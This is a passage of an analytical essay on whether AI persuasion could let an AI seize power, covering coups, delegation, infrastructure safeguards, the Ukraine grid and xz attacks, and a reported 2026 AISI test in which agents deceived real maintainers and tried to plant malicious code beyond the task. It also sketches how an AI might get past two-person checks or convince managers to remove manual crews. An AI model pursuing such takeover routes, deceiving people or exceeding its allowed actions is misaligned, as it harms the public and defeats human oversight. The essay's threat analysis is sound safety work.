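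In August 1991, the men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment. Ten years earlier, King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh credits the broadcast with defeating the coup.

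This is the best historical support for the idea that a few conversations could change who rules a country. A false belief about what other people are about to do could be enough, even if nobody adopts new values.

However, the belief has to be public. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh relies on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Singh told On the Media that Twitter spreads information very well but privately, while a coup needs something more like a public square. AI has shown its persuasive skill in private chats. If a chatbot assures a general that the other generals are about to rebel, he can't tell whether they have heard the same thing, and asking them would be dangerous.

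A broadcast would solve that problem only if the audience believed it. Singh thinks the Turkish plotters of 2016 made a mistake when they had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. A general who shows his face on television is risking his life, so viewers infer that he expects to win. An AI has no life to risk, so it would need a real general to appear.

Singh's critics also doubt that loyalty matters as little as the theory implies. Orbach points out that the data begin only in 1950 and that seven of the eight cases Singh examines closely come from Ghana. In Berlin in July 1944, the officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was behind them, but they lost support once Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join the rebels until the emperor, whom both sides regarded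 as divine, ordered his generals to crush the rebellion. Officers like these belong in the bottom row of the table. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a Ghanaian case from 1967, in which the plotters controlled the message but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

Seizing power by changing who people expect to win works best where loyalties are already weak, and most people who succeed at it start with troops. Singh found that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher rank. Power gained this way may not last. Soldiers overthrew Ghana's government four times between 1966 and 1981. An AI that gained power because everyone expected it to win could lose it as soon as they expected something else, and it would then not have achieved a takeover.

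### Front men, money and institutions

Even after a successful coup, a human general would be giving the orders. James Fodor, who objected that takeover stories often define the AI as socially skilled, thinks that relying on such a front man would be highly dangerous for the AI. He argues that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won followers largely through their physical presence, speeches and personal record, and that it isn't clear how text or video could inspire the same devotion.

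Fodor may overrate speeches, since Hitler's seem to have moved few votes, but makes a good point about the front man. The followers would be loyal to *him*, and the kind of person who can seize a country also tends to get rid of inconvenient patrons. The German conservatives who helped make Hitler chancellor in January 1933 expected to control him, but he pushed them aside within eighteen months.

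*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that AI surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates, and an AI could presumably watch its dictator the same way. But a dictator can set up mass surveillance only after he has won power, so the AI would have to trust him until then.

If persuasion failed, an AI might pay people to obey it. Fodor replies that governments can freeze accounts and block transfers. If the AI had territory, they could blockade it or impose sanctions. Vladimir Putin has more power than an AI could easily acquire, and he still struggles to get his way with his neighbours and his own population. A government can freeze an account only if it knows whose it is, so an AI might keep its money in the names of human allies. The allies would then legally own the money, and the AI would have little recourse if they kept it.

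Grace argues more generally that a person's power depends far more on whether other people employ them, pay them, listen to them or have elected them president than on how clever they are. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the exceptionally clever John von Neumann worked on it. In Grace's view, someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of what society has already produced, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good.

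The same reasoning applies to anyone an AI might win over. A defence minister can move tanks because thousands of officers accept that ministers may give such orders. The minister cannot pass that acceptance on to an AI, and would lose it by ordering something bizarre, such as shelling the central bank. An AI that wins over one official can therefore use that official only for what the institution will let the official do.

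Because institutions hold so much power, someone who influences the right office can redirect a lot of it as long as the orders look normal. Grace concedes that AIs would probably be better than humans at absorbing society's knowledge and coordinating with each other, and that they might take power in the long run if their circumstances changed.

### Rival persuaders

Grace argues that a superhuman AI persuader should be compared with humans who have the latest AI tools, whereas takeover stories usually feature one such persuader in a world of unaided humans. The elite debaters who lost to AI in the 2026 contest would presumably have closed most of the gap with access to the same models.

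People disagree about what happens when everybody has persuasive AI tools. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects more people to compete for power, which would spread it more evenly. Kokotajlo expects the opposite, since large movements have more money and data to build better tools. Governments might also try to keep persuasive AI for themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that this would risk concentrating power in governments, and authoritarian ones could use the technology to stay in office.

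In a coup, the defenders have the easier job because they need only create enough doubt, while the plotters must convince most officers that they will win. The mildly loyal officer in the table would join if he expected a 70% chance of success, but not if a rival talked him down to 55%. The rival could also speak openly, which the plotters could not do until the last moment.

None of this helps if the rivals want the same thing. If the president and the general both take advice from copies of one model, they may mistake its advice for two independent opinions.

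### The difficulty of keeping a plot secret

The Gunpowder Plot of 1605 had only thirteen known members. Days before they meant to blow up the English Parliament, Lord Monteagle received an anonymous letter advising him to stay away, which led the authorities to search the building.

An AI that asked people to help it seize power would face the same danger with every person it approached. If each of *n* people has an independent 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody does is 0.95ⁿ. That comes to about 36% for 20 people and 8% for 50. The results for other rates of reporting are as follows:

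| Chance that each person reports it | Nobody reports: 5 people | Nobody reports: 20 people | Nobody reports: 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | Almost 0% |

The risk of a leak depends on how many people the AI approaches, which will be larger than the number who agree. If one person in five says yes, finding ten helpers takes about 50 approaches. An AI twice as persuasive would need about 25, and its chance of staying undetected would rise from 8% to about 28%. Greater persuasive skill makes secrecy easier, but in this example the plot would still probably leak.

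These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows the real rate of reporting. They also assume that people decide independently. Suppose instead that in half of all such groups nobody would ever report anything, while in the other half each person has a 10% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 5%, but the chance that none of 50 people reports it is now about 50%. Officials may also ignore a report, especially if it sounds implausible, such as a claim that a chatbot is planning a revolution.

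A better reply from defenders is that the helpers may not know what their work is for. Someone who thinks they are doing routine work has nothing to report. Most of the people who enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were helping to build a bomb. But the comparison makes the AI's task look easier than it would be, because the project had a government to pay its workers, guard its sites and vouch for its purpose. Even with that support, some people who knew the purpose leaked secrets, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

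The July 1944 plot against Hitler shows that people can help a coup without knowing it, but may turn against it once they find out. The conspirators used an official plan for putting down unrest so that army units would act for them while believing they were protecting the state. On their orders, Major Otto Remer's battalion sealed off the government quarter in Berlin. When Goebbels put Remer on the telephone to Hitler, Remer realised what he had been doing and turned his troops against the conspirators.

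People who don't know they are helping to seize power can therefore be led to do a lot of the preparation, and perhaps some drastic things, if these look like part of their job. But once the seizure is in the open, they can see what they have been helping with, and anyone who objects can change sides. An AI would avoid that moment if people had already willingly given it control, for reasons that had little to do with its skill at persuasion.

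### Giving AI control because it is useful

Human drivers may soon be rare because cars will drive better without them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* extends this reasoning to all decisions. It argues that as AI systems become much more competent than people, people will leave most decisions to them wherever competence matters. The systems will also be able to manipulate situations to take some decisions that nobody gave them. In this argument, humans will then have lost control of the future, which will go badly by human standards. The manipulation involves something like persuasion, but people would delegate the other decisions simply because the systems work well.

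The main counterargument on the same page is that people already own a lot of software that is far better than they are at its job, and it hasn't disempowered them. A driver who follows a satnav's route still chooses the destination and can tell whether they have arrived. Delegation becomes dangerous when the person who delegates can't check the results, as in an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI Impacts quotes. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. All the candidates interview well, and the child can't tell the honest ones from those who are only good at seeming honest.

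In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They draw an analogy with driverless cars and argue that once an AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to give it authority becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

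Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the Axios report by calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports his view that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

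Others in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that his colleagues in the field have largely accepted that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who said much the same, and who thought permanent rule by a benevolent AI would still be much better than everyone dying. These accounts are evidence about attitudes in a small industry, but they don't show what voters or generals would accept.

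None of these people describes an AI that persuades anyone. If people hand over decisions because the AI is good at making them, an unpersuasive system that gets things right could end up with more power than a persuasive one that nobody trusts. Superhuman persuasion is therefore not necessary for humans to lose control, so showing that AI would never out-argue a good salesman would not show that we were safe. The problems with front men, rivals and informers suggest that superhuman persuasion may not be sufficient either.

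People can take back a decision they have delegated, so delegation isn't yet takeover. Amodei's distinction between governing and finishing a task is clear only at the extremes. An AI that drafts a national budget is completing a task, but if ministers approve every draft because they can no longer judge one, the AI is effectively governing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. By then they might still have the legal right to take back control but not know how to use it.

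Persuasion could speed this up. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what an AI would do if it could persuade anyone but couldn't run a civilisation without humans. Another answered that it would convince everyone that the problem of making AI safe had been solved, encourage them to build robots that could do the humans' work, and only then take over. The second reader added that, until the takeover, events would look much the same if the problem really had been solved. The plan requires a modest number of executives and officials to believe something that they would like to believe anyway and that their competitors are already acting on, but it doesn't require anyone to commit treason or keep a secret.

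Human experts also give self-serving advice, and often exaggerate the threats their own field deals with. Democracies have survived this because politicians hear from other experts and can dismiss their own advisers. These checks would work less well on an AI adviser that also summarized what the other experts said.

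## Could persuasion give an AI control of infrastructure?

"Control" of infrastructure can mean several very different things. In the simple version of the takeover argument, a persuasive AI could control power stations, banks and data centres through the people who run them. But a stranger who talks a receptionist into letting him into a power station can't yet cut off anyone's electricity, let alone run the grid.

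### Four things that "control" can mean

| Kind of control | What it would mean at a power company | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Getting into the company's network or control room | A way past the people or software guarding the entrance |
| Disruption | Cutting off a district's electricity | Enough knowledge of the equipment to make it stop |
| Direction | Deciding which districts get electricity while the grid keeps working | Enough knowledge to run the equipment properly |
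| Lasting control | Continuing to decide while the engineers try to take the grid back | A way to defeat people who can reach the equipment |

Each kind is usually harder to get than the one above it. For example, disabling a system usually takes less skill than operating it. Only lasting control comes close to takeover.

Security engineers distinguish getting into a system from disrupting it. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats, divides such attacks into two stages. Attackers complete the first when they get into the network, but it can take months of further work to complete the second, which requires changing what the equipment does.

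Disrupting infrastructure would be less useful to an AI than to a saboteur, because the AI needs electricity for its own computers. It might threaten a blackout to get its way, but that would be coercion rather than persuasion, and the threat would stop working once engineers had shut the AI out.

### Safeguards that don't rely on one person

Organisations that run dangerous or valuable systems try to ensure that one person's mistake isn't enough to cause a disaster.

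Many banks require two managers to approve a large payment. If an AI could deceive one manager in five, and the two managers judged the request separately, it would get both signatures only one time in 25. But if the second manager signs because the first one has, or if both rely on the same AI's summary of the request, the chance rises to nearly one in five. If the AI tried 25 independent pairs of managers, it would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one payment approved, but on average 24 of the pairs would refuse, and any of them could report the attempt.

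Separating duties means dividing a job so that nobody can complete it alone. For instance, the clerk who adds new suppliers to a company's accounts shouldn't also pay them. SANS and E-ISAC suggest something similar for power grids, where one workstation might operate only the switches in the east of a region and another only those in the west. Someone who deceived the operator in the east could then black out only half the region.

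Physical limits work regardless of what anyone believes. A boiler's safety valve opens when the steam pressure gets high enough, even if an AI has convinced the engineer that the pressure is normal. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends one-way links, hardware connections that let readings out of a control network but no commands in. It advises against relying on software settings to make a link one-way, because an intruder could change them.

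Manual operation lets staff run equipment when they can't trust the computers. CISA tells companies to plan how to operate or shut down safely if the control system is actively working against them. The advice concerns human attackers, but it would apply equally well to a company whose control system included an AI.

People can remove any of these safeguards, and they often have reasons to. A second signature delays payments, and crews who can work a substation by hand are expensive to keep for an emergency that may never come. An AI trying to get rid of the crews could argue, perhaps with accurate figures, that cutting them would save money, so it wouldn't have to argue for sabotage.

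### The Ukrainian blackout of 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. The US government later blamed the Russian state. CyOTE (2025), an American programme that studies attacks on industrial systems, traces the groundwork to May 2014, when deceptive emails probably gave the attackers their first access. CISA was more cautious in its alert, saying only that it suspected the emails were the way in.

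If the emails did work, they worked on a few office staff, whose computers didn't operate the grid. The attackers then spent at least six months inside the companies' networks, learning how three different control systems worked. SANS and E-ISAC consider this patient preparation the attackers' greatest strength, ahead of their tools and technical expertise.

The blackout lasted several hours, and three hours at one of the companies. Staff switched to manual operation. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary from a NATO-linked cyber defence centre, describes how people restored the substations on site. The attackers had damaged equipment to slow the repairs, and the companies were still running under constraints two months later. Even so, SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of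 the country's consumers.

The attackers therefore got access and caused a disruption. They also briefly controlled the equipment, but they used that control to switch things off, and they lost it to people who could drive to a substation. They may not have wanted more. CCDCOE thinks they were most likely testing what a remote attack could do, so the case doesn't show how much such attackers could achieve.

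An AI might do more damage than the human attackers, who hit three companies within half an hour. Many copies of an AI could prepare attacks on hundreds of companies at once, and there might not be enough repair crews for all of them. Some grids may also be so automated that few people know how to run them by hand. A long national blackout could kill a great many people. But to run the grid against the wishes of people who can reach the equipment, the AI would still need a way to keep them out, such as armed guards or robots.

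### Two deceived insiders

Deception played a much larger part in the attack on xz Utils, a free file-compression program that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer, maintained the program and decided which changes went into it. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin harmless improvements in October 2021. The following spring, other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over the project. Collin replied that it was a hobby and that he had long-term mental health problems. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the program directly.

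In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. The software developer Andres Freund discovered it in late March while investigating unusually slow logins. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that the code had by then reached some test versions of Linux and one version that updates continuously, but that Freund apparently caught it before anyone could use it.

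This case supports the takeover argument more than any of the others. By winning one tired volunteer's trust, an attacker nearly got into a huge number of computers. The people who ran those computers didn't need persuading, because they already trusted the updates. Collin had good reason to accept the help, since most of it was real. An AI could be just as helpful to hundreds of projects at once and wait as long as it needed to.

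But after more than two years of preparation, the attacker had only about five weeks before Freund found the backdoor. Meanwhile, programmers on another project had removed a connection the backdoor relied on, as part of a general effort to simplify their software. According to Cox, this would apparently have defeated the attack anyway. A persuader who has won over one maintainer can't stop strangers on other projects from making ordinary decisions that ruin the plan.

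Access through the backdoor would also not have been enough to control whatever the computers were running. To take over a power company, the attacker would still have had to learn how that company's equipment worked, as the attackers in Ukraine did. The backdoor's discovery isn't very reassuring, though, because Freund was lucky to notice the problem, and we don't know how many similar attacks nobody has noticed.

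The fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees, was much quicker. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to Fortune (2024), he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the financial officer and other colleagues. The South China Morning Post reports that he sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million, over a week in 15 transfers to five bank accounts.

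An AI could do a lot with that much money, including rent a large amount of computing power. But the employee could give away only what his job allowed him to send. Arup told CNN that the fraud had not affected its financial stability or operations and that none of its internal systems had been compromised (WebJosh, *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*). The fraudsters also needed him to keep believing them, and Business Insider reports that he realised what had happened when he contacted headquarters after about a week.

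The video call shows how a second opinion can fail. The employee thought several colleagues had confirmed the request, but the fraudsters had supplied all of them. Approval by two people protects a company only if the second person is real and the first can reach them through a channel the deceiver doesn't control. If the employee had called headquarters before the first transfer, using a number he already knew, the fraud would probably have failed.

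### AISI's incident of July 2026

People planned all three of these attacks. But in July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive people without anyone telling them to, during a test at AISI, the British institute whose research on deception and relationships was described earlier. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models.

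UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

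SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, had helped by warning the maintainer about the code. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and its replies made him start to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that he had been right. Mythos 5 is a different version of Claude from the one he used.

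Persuasive skill is of little use to an AI that has picked the wrong person to persuade. Even if the maintainer had approved the code, the agent would have been no closer to solving the challenge, because it had wrongly concluded that the project would lead it to its target in the simulated network. The project's real users might still have suffered.

AISI warns against reading too much into the incident. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so members of the public couldn't have used the models in this form. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the limits of the task to succeed, although some agents went beyond them even with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. There were few events, and AISI couldn't say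 how likely such behaviour was elsewhere or exactly when the agents understood that their targets were real. It found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent broke out of the test environment.

But AISI also writes that "in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on human vigilance and not on a reliable technical barrier. A tired maintainer with nobody to warn him might have approved the code. AISI was also slow to notice the behaviour, which began on 25 July. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system only on 28 July, and AISI then stopped the tests within an hour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and that AISI's cyber tests no longer have open internet access by default.

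To find out whether this was an isolated event, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Six models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other four in 8% or fewer. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

These figures show how often models make the attempt, not how often they would succeed against real people. Models might also make the attempt more or less often in a real setting. The rate might be lower for GPT-6 Astra, because it usually reasoned that the results it was seeing were fake, and higher for the newer Anthropic models, because they often suspected that they were being tested.

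When Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, and less often mentioned harm to other people. So outside barriers seem to have prevented more of this model's attacks than its own restraint did.

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over anything, and deception was one of the methods they found. The incident is therefore weak evidence for the sixth premise, that an AI would aim at takeover. But it shows that an AI may deceive people to reach an ordinary goal, even if it doesn't want power and nobody told it to lie.

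### Getting in without persuading anyone

An AI that is good at finding flaws in software may not need to deceive anyone to get access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), which covers the three cases known by July, reports that Claude used basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

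AI systems can also complete much harder attacks in simulations. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes AISI's results for a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview from spring 2026. The model completed an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and one on a simulated industrial site called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Neither simulation had defenders who fought back, so we can learn something about access and disruption from these results, but very little about lasting control.

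An AI with these skills would have little reason to spend two years befriending a volunteer programmer. Deception might still be the faster way to get into a well-protected system, and an AI could combine it with hacking, as the attackers in Ukraine seem to have done. But the danger to infrastructure could grow a great deal even if AI became no more persuasive.

In the Ukrainian and xz cases, the attackers gained access by deceiving one person or a few, but technical skill and months of undetected work determined how far they got. They kept their access longest while their activity went unnoticed. The attackers in Ukraine had access for at least six months but lost control of the grid within hours of using it, and Jia Tan could change xz Utils for more than a year but lost that ability about five weeks after releasing the backdoor.

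Persuasion might therefore help an AI most after it had gained access to the system. The AI could use a flaw in a grid's software to open the switches, but a crew could close them again. To prevent this, the AI would have to convince the engineers that nothing was wrong, or have convinced their managers years earlier that the company no longer needed a crew.
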